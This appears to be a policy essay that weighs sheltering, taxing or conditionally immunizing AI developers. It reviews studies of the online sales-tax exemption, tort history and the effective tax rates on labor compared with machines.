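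The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues for sheltering AI itself. In June 2026, ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* gave four reasons not to tax AI computing power. The tax would slow productivity growth, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to average 1.4% a year over the next decade, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. It would push data centers to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. It would do little for tax revenue. Labor's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before total revenue fell, and its average decline over 73 years has been about 0.1 points a year. Finally, the tax would guard against mass unemployment that ITIF thinks is extraordinarily unlikely. The last two arguments rely on history, which is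 a weak guide if AI can do kinds of work that no earlier machine could.

The main objection to sheltering an industry from liability is that other people bear the harm. Chander accepts this. He writes that the people whom internet companies harmed were scattered and unorganized, though so were the people who benefited, and he asks whether the privileges should have been temporary. He also considers the textbook alternative of openly subsidizing an industry instead of changing the liability rules, but answers that only very large subsidies could have offset a risk big enough to close a business. That argument applies better to a start-up that one lawsuit could close than to a large AI developer that can raise billions of dollars and buy insurance.

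### Make AI bear its full cost

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that because the government taxes wages but not AI, an employer who automates a job saves the payroll tax, which is "functionally a tax break". Suppose a clerk earns $50,000. The employer's 7.65% share of payroll tax brings the total cost to $53,825. An AI service that does the same work for $52,000 costs $2,000 more than the clerk's wage, but the employer still saves $1,825 by switching.

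Casar would tax AI providers on both the tokens they process and the computing power they use, so that a company could not avoid the tax by changing how it counts tokens. The rate would be higher for use by large corporations than for use by individuals. Because the tax is on use, not profit, it would raise money even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made a profit. The money would pay for a jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. To critics who say mass unemployment may never come, he replies that he would rather have the program ready and not need it.

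An economist might object that comparing a taxed clerk with an untaxed machine ignores the taxes paid on the money spent on AI. The provider spends the $52,000 on engineers, who pay tax on their wages, and on electricity and chips, whose makers also pay taxes, and whatever remains is taxable profit. Casar's supporters can answer that payroll tax reaches only the part of the $52,000 that ends up as wages, so there is still a gap, even if it is smaller than 7.65%, and the two sides then disagree only about its size.

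Casar also has two aims that call for different tax rates. Closing the gap between clerk and machine takes a tax exactly as large as the gap. He also wants to adjust the rate until AI stops raising unemployment, as regulators adjust the fee on phone companies that funds cheap service for poor households. That rate could be several times the size of the gap, and the law would then favor the clerk. Casar accepts this, saying that slower adoption is "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would have longer to adapt. This is Polanyi's argument about the rate of change, and it needs its own defense, because the goal of a level playing field doesn't justify a tax larger than the gap.

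Whether AI companies would move abroad, as ITIF warns, depends on how Congress designs the tax. A tax on data centers in Virginia gives companies a reason to build in Brazil, but moving would not avoid a tax on AI that Americans use, because the customers would still be in the United States. Similarly, the buyer's address decides which state's use tax applies. Casar would also tax the computing power that companies use to train models, and developers could still move that training abroad. He answers the worry about competition from China with a political argument, refusing "a race to the bottom" that workers in both countries would lose.

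A much older dispute bears on the harm AI does, the other half of its full cost. Morton Horwitz, a legal historian at Harvard, argued in *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977) that American judges had subsidized industry by changing the rules on accidents. In his account, anyone who injured a neighbor before industrialization was generally strictly liable, but courts then moved to negligence, which required the victim to prove carelessness. For example, if only one in four field fires started by locomotive sparks came from provable carelessness, farmers bore three-quarters of the losses and the railroad saved that amount. Horwitz thought the burden of development fell on "the weakest and least active elements in the population".

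Chander, the leading defender of legal shelter, cites Horwitz as a precedent for his own argument. He and the critics of subsidies therefore largely agree on what American law did for the internet, but they disagree about whether the benefits justified the harms.

Gary Schwartz, a tort scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked Horwitz's account against the case records. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin, 2002) describes how he read every accident and injury opinion that the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century. He later added South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. He found little support for the strict liability that Horwitz said judges had abandoned. English law was unclear even in 1616, when a soldier shot a comrade by mistake. The judges rejected his plea that it was an accident, but also remarked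 that the shooting did not seem inevitable or free of negligence.

Schwartz also found that nineteenth-century judges applied the negligence rule firmly to industry and were reluctant to dismiss a claim on the ground that the victim had been careless too. Railroads owed their passengers something close to strict liability. Peter Karsten, another historian, similarly found that injured plaintiffs met no new "roadblocks and hurdles", as quoted in Open Casebook.

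Schwartz admitted a large exception for workers. A railroad employee hurt on the job usually lost in court, because judges held that he had accepted the risks of the work, including the carelessness of his fellow employees. Schwartz suggested that judges felt pity for sailors and kinship with passengers but neither for railroad workers. Rabin finds this explanation strained, because the same defenses defeated other workers too. In his view, judges treated a workplace injury as a matter of contract and assumed that wages already compensated workers for the danger.

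Rabin largely accepts Schwartz's reading of the cases but doubts that they fully represent the law. Under nineteenth-century law, someone hurt by a defective ladder could rarely sue the manufacturer, because he had bought it from a shop and had no contract with the maker. Few lawyers would have filed such a claim, so it doesn't appear in the opinions Schwartz read. Governments, charities and landowners had their own protections. The reported cases show a strict negligence rule, but that rule covered only part of the harm.

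The economist Jenny Wahl (2002) argues in *Twice-Told Tales* that anyone alleging a legal subsidy must provide an accurate picture of the earlier law, a fair account of what would otherwise have happened, strong evidence that the law moved in the alleged direction, and proof that judges intended it. She thinks Horwitz fails on all four. The last test matters for claims about judges' motives, but a law can be a subsidy without any such intent, as the sales-tax exemption shows. The other three tests apply directly to AI. Critics who say that lax liability rules subsidize AI have to show what a court would otherwise make a developer pay.

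If Schwartz is right, his account also undermines the case for shelter, because American railroads grew enormously while courts made them pay for injuries they carelessly caused to passengers and neighbors. Defenders of shelter can reply that the railroads mostly did not pay for workers' injuries, and that some claims never reached a court.

It is also hard to decide which losses belong in the full cost. Even strict liability would not have made a textile mill pay the hand weavers whose trade it took, because the law has never treated ordinary competition as an injury. The harm from a chatbot's dangerous advice to a customer is a cost of using the chatbot, but when a chatbot does a clerk's job more cheaply, the clerk's loss is partly someone else's gain, in lower prices or higher profits. Casar's supporters can reply that some of the clerk's loss benefits nobody, such as months without work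 and skills employers no longer want. That part is a reason to tax AI or help the clerk, but not to let the clerk sue.

### Protection in exchange for safety measures

Some people would give AI companies immunity, but only if they take specified safety measures. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would for example shield developers who publish certain documents about their models. Supporters of this approach argue that the threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent when victims cannot prove which system harmed them, cannot afford to sue, or are suing a company with too little money to pay. A developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm will spend too little on preventing it.

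A hypothetical example shows how exchanging immunity for safety measures could help. Suppose a model would do $100 million of harm, and courts would make its developer pay for half. A safety measure costing $30 million would prevent $40 million of the harm, so it is worth taking. But the developer would save only $20 million in damages, so it would not take the measure. If the law offered full immunity to any developer that did, the developer would accept, because it would spend $30 million to avoid $50 million in damages.

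| Rule | Harm done | Developer pays | Victims bear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, half enforced | $100m | $50m | $50m | $100m |
| Immunity for the $30m safety measure | $60m | $30m | $60m | $90m |
| Immunity for $1m of paperwork that prevents nothing | $100m | $1m | $100m | $101m |

The safety measure lowers the total cost by $10 million, but it leaves the victims worse off because they now bear all of the remaining harm. The government could correct this by also requiring the developer to put $15 million into a compensation fund. The developer and the victims would then each bear $45 million, less than under liability alone. The Price-Anderson Act set up a similar arrangement for nuclear operators.

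The last row of the table illustrates the usual objection. If the condition is only paperwork, the developer avoids nearly all its costs and the public gets nothing in return. Safety can also get worse. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm would spend $10 million on a repair that prevents $30 million of harm, because the repair saves it $15 million in damages. An immune developer has no such reason to do more than the condition requires. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, so they are well placed to propose conditions, and a paperwork condition saves them the most.

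The internet laws partly support this worry. Congress put Section 230's protection under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking of offensive material, but Chander points out that a website did not have to block anything to get the main immunity. A platform can lose the copyright safe harbor, however, if it ignores a proper complaint. Chander attributes the difference to lobbying. Hollywood was rich and organized and fought the exemptions, while nobody represented the people whom strangers would defame online years later. Future victims of AI agents are in much the same position.

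Conditions are also hard to word. In Europe, eBay could lose its immunity for counterfeit goods if it took an active part in the listings, or if it knew facts from which a "diligent economic operator" would have realized that an offer was unlawful. The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice sent the case back to a national court to decide what eBay had known. A vague condition like this is hard to satisfy with paperwork, but it leaves a company unsure whether it has complied. A precise condition gives more certainty but may miss the harm. The actress Christianne Carafano sued a dating site after someone posted a false profile with her home address. She lost because of Section 230, and Chander notes that a rule requiring removal after a complaint would not have helped her, since the site had acted promptly.

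Supporters of the exchange can answer that an agency could write and update the conditions, and that the reward can be smaller than full immunity, such as a cap on damages or a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut. These changes make the exchange safer for the public but less attractive to developers. In the example, no developer would accept conditions costing more than the $50 million of liability it escapes. If courts made developers pay for only a tenth of the harm, that limit would be $10 million, and no developer would take the $30 million measure. The exchange therefore works only if developers would otherwise face fairly strong liability.

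### Falling cost and rising ability

Skeptics think the other three groups exaggerate what law can do. They have a good argument from retail. The sales-tax exemption was 28 years old when Amazon opened, and catalog companies had used it all that time without emptying the shopping streets. The new factor in the 1990s was the web, which let one bookseller offer more than a million titles. On this view, the exemption gave online sellers a small advantage, but they would have outcompeted stores without it.

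Under the formula for the time value of a wedge, a payroll-tax gap of 7.65% brings a switch to AI forward by about nine months if the cost of AI relative to workers falls 10% a year, but by only about 12 days if it falls tenfold in a year. In the second case, a tax would have to make AI ten times as expensive to delay the switch by even one year.

The weakness of this argument is that the AI service is only part of the cost of automating a job. Suppose automating a task costs $100, of which $20 is the AI service and $80 is staff to check its work, changes to other software, and insurance. If the AI service becomes ten times cheaper in a year, the total falls only to $82, and the tax gap equals about four and a half months of that decline. Another tenfold fall brings the total to $80.20, after which cheaper AI can save at most 20 cents more. If a worker would do the task for $78, or $83.97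 with payroll tax, the employer automates after the first year only because of the tax.

Skeptics answer that AI is also becoming more capable. A system that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking and costs less to insure, so the $80 falls as well. Their view therefore depends more on AI's ability than on its price. Expected liability may not shrink as reliably as the cost of checking, because employers give better systems bigger jobs. An agent that makes half as many mistakes but handles ten times as much money could cost more to insure than the one it replaced.

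Falling costs can offset a tax or expected damages, which add a percentage to the price, but they cannot overcome an injunction. In Chander's Netflix example, the company could not have offered its Facebook feature to Americans even if the feature had been free to build. Falling costs are therefore a stronger reason to ignore a modest tax on AI than to ignore a rule that lets a court stop an agent from operating.

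### Where the views part

These arguments depend largely on four questions of fact. One is how much the exemptions helped online retail. Chander's admiration and Horwitz's complaint are both better supported if the exemptions moved much buying from shops to websites, and the skeptics' case is stronger if they moved little. Another is how much the tax on a worker differs from the tax on the AI that could replace that worker, because Casar's case for a level playing field supports a tax only as large as that difference.

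There is also disagreement about how liability affects speed and safety. Chander thinks it frightens investors away from useful products, while supporters of the exchange think it prevents too little harm on its own. Both could be right, since a rule can stop a good product and still fail to make a bad one safer. The last question is whether lawmakers can end an exemption once an industry relies on it. The infant-industry argument assumes they can, and so does any exchange whose conditions an agency must tighten as AI changes.

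## What the exemptions did to online sales and shop jobs

The sales-tax exemption saved online shoppers 8% or more in high-tax cities and nothing in states without a sales tax, and Amazon began collecting the tax on different dates in different states. Several groups of researchers have used these differences to estimate how much of online retail depended on the exemption. Their estimates agree fairly well on Amazon's sales, less well on who gained when Amazon lost sales, and hardly at all on jobs.

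### How much less people would have bought

*In a World Without Borders* (Goolsbee 1998) made the first estimate, using a mail survey that the market research company Forrester had commissioned in December 1997. About 25,000 respondents had internet access, and about a fifth of them had bought something online. Goolsbee matched each person to the local sales-tax rate. Among people with similar incomes, education and other traits, those facing a tax rate one percentage point higher were half a percentage point more likely to have bought online.

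Goolsbee checked whether people in high-tax places bought more online because more of them liked computers. He compared people who lived in the same metropolitan area but on opposite sides of a state line, as in New York or Philadelphia. The tax had a larger effect in this comparison, and from it he calculated that applying existing sales taxes to the web would cut the number of online buyers by up to 24%. He also found that people in high-tax places were no more likely to own a computer or spend time online. They were more likely to buy books and software on the web, which saved them tax, but no more likely to buy insurance or shares, which didn't.

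Buying airline tickets and flowers online saved no tax either, yet people in high-tax places bought more of them online. The link was about half as strong as for books. Goolsbee suggests that the tax saving on other goods led people to make a first online purchase, after which they were less afraid of typing in a card number. This is plausible, but it makes tickets and flowers a less clean check than insurance.

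The 24% is a share of buyers, not of dollars, because the survey recorded only whether someone had ever bought online. Someone who had bought once counted as much as someone who bought every week. The people surveyed were also early users of a very small market, and later shoppers may have cared less about the tax.

Einav, Knoepfle and colleagues (2012), in *Sales Taxes and Internet Commerce*, report that researchers who repeated the exercise with a 2001 government survey found a sensitivity only a quarter as large. Einav and colleagues' own study uses the fact that in 2010 eBay shoppers saw an item's picture and price in a list but didn't learn the seller's location until they clicked. Only shoppers in the seller's state had to pay sales tax. Shoppers in and out of state had all wanted the item enough to click, so the difference in how often the two groups bought it gives the effect of the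 tax, after adjusting for distance and a general preference for home-state sellers.

The data covered 275,020 listings and about 6.8 million page views, roughly one in five of which ended in a purchase. A 5% tax made a shopper about 10% less likely to buy. eBay supplied the data and one of the four researchers ran its research laboratory, but the design leaves little room for a slanted result. The experiment's main limit is that a shopper who abandoned a taxed listing could buy the same thing from another eBay seller, so it measures how readily people switch between sellers, not how readily they go back to a shop.

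*Can Taxes Shape an Industry?* (Baugh, Ben-David and Park, 2014) is the study closest to the policy question. It tracks the bank and card transactions of 275,437 households that had spent more than $200 at Amazon in 2011. About two-thirds lived in the 19 states where Amazon started collecting sales tax between July 2012 and February 2015. The study compares the change in those households' Amazon spending with the change over the same months in states where the rules stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of nationwide influences such as Christmas or Amazon's own growth.

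Before the tax, households in the 19 states spent an average of $39.00 a month at Amazon. Afterward they spent $3.65 less, not counting the tax itself, a fall of 9.4%. The tax raised prices by about 7.5% on average, so each 1% added to the price cut purchases by about 1.2%. Economists call this an elasticity of −1.2.

Spending fell much more on expensive goods than on cheap ones. Spending on purchases of at least $250 fell by 29.1%, an elasticity of −3.9, and for purchases of $700 or more the elasticity was −6.8. A 10% tax adds $1 to the price of a $10 item, which few people will spend ten minutes trying to save, but it adds $100 to the price of a $1,000 television. Lower-income households also cut back more than higher-income ones, by 9.9% compared with 7.0%.

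The fall began sharply in the month the tax took effect, after a small burst of buying just before, and lasted through the period studied. This timing makes other causes unlikely. But the households were younger and more urban than the country as a whole, and all were already Amazon customers, so the study misses anyone the tax would have kept from trying Amazon. The figure also depends somewhat on the method, since a calculation that gave less weight to large sums produced an elasticity of only −0.83.

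Hossain (2022), in *A world without borders revisited*, later used records of online shopping and the same staggered dates to estimate an elasticity of −1.9, which implies that Amazon's revenue fell by 13% when it began collecting sales tax. Houde, Newberry and Seim (2017), in *Nexus Tax Laws and Economies of Density in E-Commerce*, estimated an elasticity of about −1.5 from a model of household spending across Amazon, other websites and physical shops. They estimated that a household that paid no tax spent 9.8% more at Amazon than it would have at the average tax rate of 6.5%.

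The table puts the estimates on a common footing by multiplying each elasticity by a 7.5% tax.

| Study | What it measured | Elasticity | Fall from a 7.5% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee | Whether a person had ever bought online by 1997 | −2.3 to −4.3 | 17% to 32% |
| Einav and colleagues | Purchases on eBay after a click, 2010 | −2 | 15% |
| Baugh and colleagues | Existing customers' Amazon spending, 2011–2015 | −1.2 to −1.4 | 9% to 11% |
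| Houde and colleagues | Household spending at Amazon, 2006–2016 | −1.5 | 11% |
| Hossain | Household spending at Amazon as it began to collect | −1.9 | 14% |

The three estimates for Amazon itself are fairly close, given that they come from different data, and they are small compared with the company's growth. Houde and colleagues find that household spending at Amazon grew about 33% a year between 2006 and 2016. At that rate, a 9.4% loss equals about four months of growth, and a 13% loss about six.

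This comparison probably understates how much the exemption mattered in the early years. The 1997 buyers in Goolsbee's study seem to have been more sensitive to tax than Amazon's customers in 2012, who had grown used to the site and its delivery. Early customers may also have helped Amazon cut its costs, which would have compounded the exemption's effect. None of these studies can show what would have happened in the 1990s with the tax in place. Investors still valued the exemption much later. The share prices of internet retailers fell after members of Congress proposed bills to end it, according to research that Baugh and colleagues cite.

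### Where the lost sales went

Shopkeepers wanted to know whether customers who stopped buying from Amazon would come back to them. Baugh and colleagues studied this in electronics, where purchases are large and specialist rivals are easy to identify. Best Buy, which had shops in most states and collected sales tax in all of those states, had no detectable gain in its shops or on its website. Newegg, an online seller that still collected tax in only three states, gained 13%. Some of the customers who left Amazon had apparently switched to another seller that didn't charge them tax.

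Newegg's 13% gain was only 25 cents a month per household, compared with the $3.65 that Amazon lost. Most of the money Amazon lost is unaccounted for. It may have gone to many shops in amounts too small to detect in the data, since a slight rise at Walmart would be hidden by grocery spending. Some households may have bought less.

Hossain reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Amazon's rivals. *A World Without Borders Revisited* (2020), the working-paper version, reports that households spent more with Amazon's taxed online competitors, such as the websites of retail chains, but no more with its untaxed ones. The two studies use different data and sets of competitors, and Newegg alone is weak evidence about untaxed sellers in general. But Hossain also found no evidence that households shifted their spending offline, which is the finding that matters most to shopkeepers.

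A retailer's accidental experiment helps explain why sales tax mattered so much online. When the company opened its first shop in a new state, it had to begin collecting sales tax there on both website and catalog orders. Kellogg Insight's *A (Sales)Taxing Proposition* reports that internet orders for full-priced goods then fell sharply, while catalog orders did not change. The tax made no difference to goods on sale in either channel. The researchers suggest that online shoppers who see a full price can look for a better one in seconds, which catalog readers can't do as easily, and that shoppers offered 30% off don't expect to find a better deal. If they are right, the exemption did much less for mail order than for the web partly because few catalog customers compared sellers closely enough to act on the same saving.

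A rough upper limit on what shops lost can be calculated from online sales, which made up 7.7% of American retail in 2016, up from 2.5% in 2006. If every online seller had been exempt, taxing them all had cut their sales by 13%, and every lost dollar had gone to a shop, shops would have gained 1% of all retail sales. With Goolsbee's 24% instead of 13%, they would have gained a little under 2%. These assumptions overstate the loss, since chains always had to collect the tax on their websites' sales and neither study of Amazon's rivals detected a return to shops. Shops that sold televisions or cameras lost far more than the average because the tax mattered most for expensive goods.

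### Warehouses on the wrong side of the border

The exemption also kept Amazon's warehouses away from its customers, because building one in a state put the exemption there at risk. Houde and colleagues traced the warehouse network from 1999 to 2018 and found that, until 2010, Amazon put its warehouses in states with few people and low taxes, close to states with many people or high taxes. It had two in Nevada near the California border, and one each in New Hampshire and Delaware, which have no sales tax and are within reach of the big East Coast cities.

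| Year | Fulfillment centers | States with one | Average miles from a household to the nearest | Households whose orders Amazon taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5 | 4 | 308 | 0% |
| 2008 | 15 | 8 | 253 | 11.3% |
| 2011 | 25 | 9 | 240 | 11.3% |
| 2014 | 57 | 17 | 127 | 69.2% |
| 2018 | 128 | 30 | 67 | 97.6% |

Between 2008 and 2011, Amazon added ten centers without increasing the share of households it charged sales tax. It then quickly gave up this strategy. Amazon did not always start collecting the tax as soon as it opened a building in a state, because it negotiated delays with state governments. For example, it opened its first facility in Tennessee in 2011 and began collecting there in 2014.

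To estimate what the rule cost, Houde and colleagues built a model in which Amazon chooses warehouse sites by weighing shipping costs, rents, wages and the sales it would lose to tax. They then simulated a law that made Amazon collect tax everywhere, regardless of where it had buildings. In this simulation, with its 2018 customers, Amazon spreads its warehouses out more. Its shipping cost per order falls by 23%, and its total cost per order, including higher rents and wages, falls by 6.3%. Its profit still falls, because customers who must pay tax buy less.

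The exemption gave Amazon more customers but also a reason to serve them from farther away at a higher cost, so it didn't simply speed up online retail. In the model, the country lost about $5 billion in total, counting buyers, Amazon, its rivals and taxpayers. That estimate depends on an assumption about how much benefit a dollar of public spending produces, and on a simplified version of Amazon's building decisions, because the full twenty-year sequence was too large to solve. The pattern of sites in the table is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the model.

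### Shop jobs and delivery jobs

If the exemption destroyed shop jobs, ending it should have brought some back. *Effects of E-commerce on Local Labor Markets* (Bauer and Fernández Guerrico, 2023) tested this with the laws that Maine, Minnesota, Missouri and West Virginia passed in 2013 to make out-of-state websites collect sales tax. It compared jobs in those states from 2010 to 2016 with jobs in nine states that passed no such law, including Iowa, Utah and Wisconsin. The comparison covered 216 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work.

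For every 100,000 people of working age, ordinary shops in the four states lost 144 jobs, or about 2%. Warehouse clubs and supercenters, such as Costco and Walmart's largest shops, gained 88 jobs, or 8%. Transportation and warehousing lost 40 jobs, or 10%, and wages there fell by 5.9%. This category covers postal and courier work but not freight, so its workers mostly deliver parcels. The net loss across all three groups was almost 100 jobs per 100,000 people.

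Delivery work naturally falls when people order less online. The job losses in ordinary shops are more surprising, and Bauer and Fernández Guerrico explain them by how people shop. Someone who stops ordering printer ink from an untaxed website may buy it at a supercenter instead of a stationer, because the supercenter is cheaper and one trip there covers many errands. They may then also buy the birthday cards and batteries they used to get from the stationer, so the stationer gains few ink sales and loses sales of cards and batteries.

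They set this out in a model with a delivery sector and three kinds of retailer: small shops, supercenters and websites. Shoppers treat the supercenter as the closest substitute for both the small shop and the website. A tax on the website then raises employment in supercenters and lowers it in small shops and delivery, if shoppers respond to prices more strongly than workers respond to wages and the sectors are of suitable sizes. The model shows that the explanation is internally consistent, but it cannot show whether the laws reduced total employment, because it assumes a fixed number of workers, all employed.

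The researchers also suggest that small retailers responded by selling online themselves, since they no longer faced a tax disadvantage there. Some evidence supports this. In less populated areas, the share of retail workers in sales jobs fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share in office and service jobs rose by 2.1 points. Employment at small shops also recovered by the fourth year after the laws passed.

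These findings are weaker than the ones about Amazon's sales, partly for reasons given in the paper. The estimated 0.8% fall in total retail employment is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The gain in supercenters and the loss in delivery work are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that chance alone would meet about one time in ten. The method also assumes that the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the laws. If they would have drifted apart anyway after 2013, by even a third as much as their largest drift before then, the result for delivery jobs would no longer hold.

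Another problem is that Bauer and Fernández Guerrico count a state as affected from the year its law passed, not from the day Amazon began collecting tax, because they worry that Amazon chose its dates to suit local conditions. Maine and Missouri, two of the four states with new laws, are not on Baugh and colleagues' list of states where Amazon had begun collecting by February 2015, so Amazon went on charging no tax there for more than a year. Wisconsin, one of the nine states treated as unaffected, is on the list from November 2013. Other websites may have complied sooner, but with this mixture the study can't cleanly measure what happens when Amazon's price advantage ends.

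There is also reason to doubt the size of the delivery effect. The paper notes that the 10% fall in delivery jobs is similar to the 9.4% fall in Amazon purchases. But Houde and colleagues estimate that Amazon had about 31% of online retail in 2016, so a 9.4% fall in its sales removes only about 3% of online orders, and couriers also carry many other things.

Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, reported in *Unfulfilled Promises* (2018) that when Amazon opened a warehouse in a county, warehousing employment there rose about 30% but total employment did not rise. Sudheer Chava and three co-authors followed the spread of a large online retailer's warehouses across US counties. According to Bauer and Fernández Guerrico's summary of that work, employment and pay in traditional retail fell near the warehouses, and pay fell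 mostly because shop workers got fewer hours. The economist Michael Mandel, by contrast, has linked online retail to job creation and rising wages.

The first two results are compatible, since job losses in shops could cancel the gains in warehouses. Mandel's result can also be compatible with them if the new jobs pay better than the old ones or appear in other counties. Bauer and Fernández Guerrico object that a warehouse draws workers and customers from neighboring counties, which Chava and his co-authors use for comparison, and that Amazon doesn't pick its sites at random. A county that was already growing would attract a warehouse, but would have gained jobs without it.

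Studies of warehouse openings cannot isolate the effect of the tax exemption on shops. When Amazon opened a warehouse in a state, it usually started collecting sales tax there, either immediately or after a negotiated delay. The opening therefore hurt shops by increasing competition for workers, but helped them by reducing Amazon's price advantage. The studies measure only the combined effect.

The ceiling on lost sales gives a better sense of how many shop jobs the exemption could have eliminated. Offline retailers employed about three times as many workers per dollar of sales as online retailers in 2010, and about three and a half times as many in 2017. If the exemption moved 1% of retail sales from shops to websites, shops lost around 1% of their jobs, and online sellers added back about a third of those, not counting couriers. Retail employs about 11% of American workers, so even 1% of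 its jobs is a large number, but it is a small part of the change that shops went through. Supercenters were already taking trade from small shops before most people had shopped online.

### What the states were missing

Estimates of the uncollected tax varied widely. In 2001 the economists Donald Bruce and William Fox forecast that states would lose about $29 billion in 2011. In 2009 they and LeAnn Luna updated the forecast to almost $31 billion, or $41 billion if online sales grew quickly, and another group forecast $62 billion. Einav and colleagues cited a figure of about $10 billion a year in 2012.

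The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in 2017 that states could collect an extra $8 billion to $13 billion that year if the law let them require sellers without a physical presence in the state to collect sales tax. By then Amazon was collecting on its own sales in every state with a sales tax, so states were missing less revenue than when Bruce and Fox made their forecasts. For *Remote Sales Tax* (2022), GAO surveyed the states about collections after the 2018 *Wayfair* decision. Twenty-two states reported $3.2 billion from out-of-state sellers for 2018, and 33 states reported $23.3 billion for 2021. Part of the rise comes from the extra states, but the average per reporting state also rose, from about $146 million to about $707 million. GAO put the national total for 2021 at about $30 billion, more than twice the top of its earlier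 range.

Soon after the decision, National Taxpayers Union's *Wayfair Revenue Estimates Come Up Short* argued that states were receiving far less than they had been promised. The later figures do not clearly refute this, because they cover more than the tax that went uncollected before the decision. About $16 billion of the 2021 total came through marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay, and some states could not separate a marketplace's own sales from those of its merchants. Amazon's own sales had already lost their exemption, so part of the money was not new. The pandemic had also moved a lot of shopping online by 2021. However, people whom GAO interviewed said that many small sellers still weren't collecting at all, so buyers owed more tax than states received.

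Fox, Luna and Enda Hargaden have since measured the decision's effect directly. In *Statutory incidence and sales tax compliance*, they estimate that it raised states' sales-tax revenue by 7.9%, mostly in states with strict compliance standards. This is reasonably close to what states told GAO. Among 29 states that gave figures for 2021, the median share of sales-tax revenue from out-of-state sellers was 6.4%, and the share was between 2% and 12% in all but two.

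They also examined prices at the level of individual barcodes and found that sellers did not cut their prices to offset the tax, so buyers paid all of it. The extra burden fell mainly on higher-income households. This suggests that while the exemption lasted, buyers received the whole implicit subsidy and sellers gained through extra sales rather than higher prices.

### Online retail after the exemption

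Ending the exemption did not reverse the growth of online shopping. According to the Census Bureau, online sales made up between 9% and 10% of retail sales in the months before *Wayfair*. The share was about 12% at the start of 2020, jumped when the pandemic began, partly fell back, and was about 16% in mid-2025.

The comparison is a weak test of how much the exemption helped online sellers. *Wayfair* mostly affected Amazon's merchants and other websites, and most of those began to charge tax at different times over the next few years. The expected effect is also too small to see. When online sales are a tenth of all retail, a 10% fall in them lowers their share by about one percentage point, and the share rose by about that much every year between 2016 and early 2020. The figures do show that online retail did not need the exemption to survive, at least by 2018.

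### The exemption from lawsuits

None of the studies above measures how protection from liability affected online retail. Their method of comparing states is hard to apply here because Section 230 took effect nationwide in 1996, leaving no unaffected states to compare. This also makes the tax estimates more reliable, because shoppers on both sides of a state line used websites with the same immunity. Comparisons with other countries have the same weakness as Chander's.

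State courts have created a more useful comparison, because Amazon can be strictly liable for its merchants' defective goods in California but generally not in Texas. A researcher could look for changes in prices, the number of merchants offering risky goods, or injuries among Californian buyers after the 2020 *Bolger* ruling. But Amazon may spread the cost of Californian lawsuits over all its customers, or apply one safety rule to every merchant in the country. Either would make the two states look alike even if the ruling had a large effect.

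The Internet Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Google and Facebook, commissioned an estimate from Christian Dippon of the consultancy NERA. His *Economic Value of Internet Intermediaries and the Role of Liability Protections* (2017) calculated that weaker protection would eliminate about 425,000 US jobs and reduce output by $44 billion a year. The funding is a reason for caution, but the study's design is a bigger one. It forecast the effect of a change that had not happened, so its total can't be checked against events as the tax estimates can. It also covered internet intermediaries as a whole, so it is of little help in estimating the effect on shopping.

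## Whether AI is taxed more lightly than the worker it replaces

Employers owe payroll tax on a clerk's wages but nothing comparable on software, which is why Casar complains that automating a job earns a tax break. But the companies that build and own machines pay tax on their profits, and their shareholders and lenders pay tax on what they receive. To compare the taxes on labor and machines, economists calculate an effective tax rate for each, which is the share of the cost of labor, or of the return on an investment, that taxes take after deductions.

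In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5% on labor. They found that the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s, and to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

This estimate of the labor tax rate starts with payroll tax, at 15.3% of salary for the employer's and worker's halves combined, and adds an average income tax of about 10%. It also treats part of the cost of health insurance and pensions as a tax. Workers seem to value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents, and counting the other 35 cents as a tax adds about three points. If those 35 cents are seen instead as waste in a clumsy insurance system, the labor rate is nearer 22.5%. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the public benefits people lose when they take a job.

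Taxes raise the return a machine must earn to satisfy investors, and the effective tax rate is the share of that return that goes to taxes. If investors require 5% a year after tax and the machine must earn 6% to provide it, the effective rate is one-sixth, or 17%. The full calculation combines corporate tax, the taxes of shareholders and lenders, and the deductions for interest and for depreciation, which is the loss of value as equipment ages. Acemoglu and colleagues use the average rate that corporations actually paid, 17.5% in 2018, instead of the official 21%. They also count bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct some or all of the cost of equipment in the year it enters use. The Congressional Budget Office did neither in its 2014 estimates and got higher rates.

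The labor tax rate is a share of everything an employer spends on a worker, but the machine tax rate is a share of only the investors' return. Most of a machine's yearly cost is its loss of value. If investors want 4.4% a year and equipment loses 15%, which is close to the averages in the paper, each dollar of equipment costs 19.4 cents a year before tax. An effective tax rate of 10% raises that by 2.5%, to 19.9 cents. A 10% effective rate on labor would raise the cost of a worker by 11%.

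### Automation that barely pays

A low tax on machines does not by itself mean that companies automate too much. Acemoglu and colleagues base their conclusion that companies do so on the tasks where a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person. A company automates every task where a machine costs less, so the last tasks it automates save almost nothing.

Suppose a self-checkout machine costs a shop $19.90 an hour and a cashier costs $20, taxes included. The shop saves 10 cents an hour by switching. At the 25.5% tax rate, $5.10 of the cashier's $20 is tax and the cashier keeps $14.90. Based on studies of people who lost their jobs, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a displaced worker's next-best option is worth about 15% less than that, here $12.67. The economy therefore spends $19.90 on equipment to free time worth $12.67. The shop ignores the difference because the cashier and the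 public budget bear it. If the machine cost $5 an hour, the switch would be well worth making.

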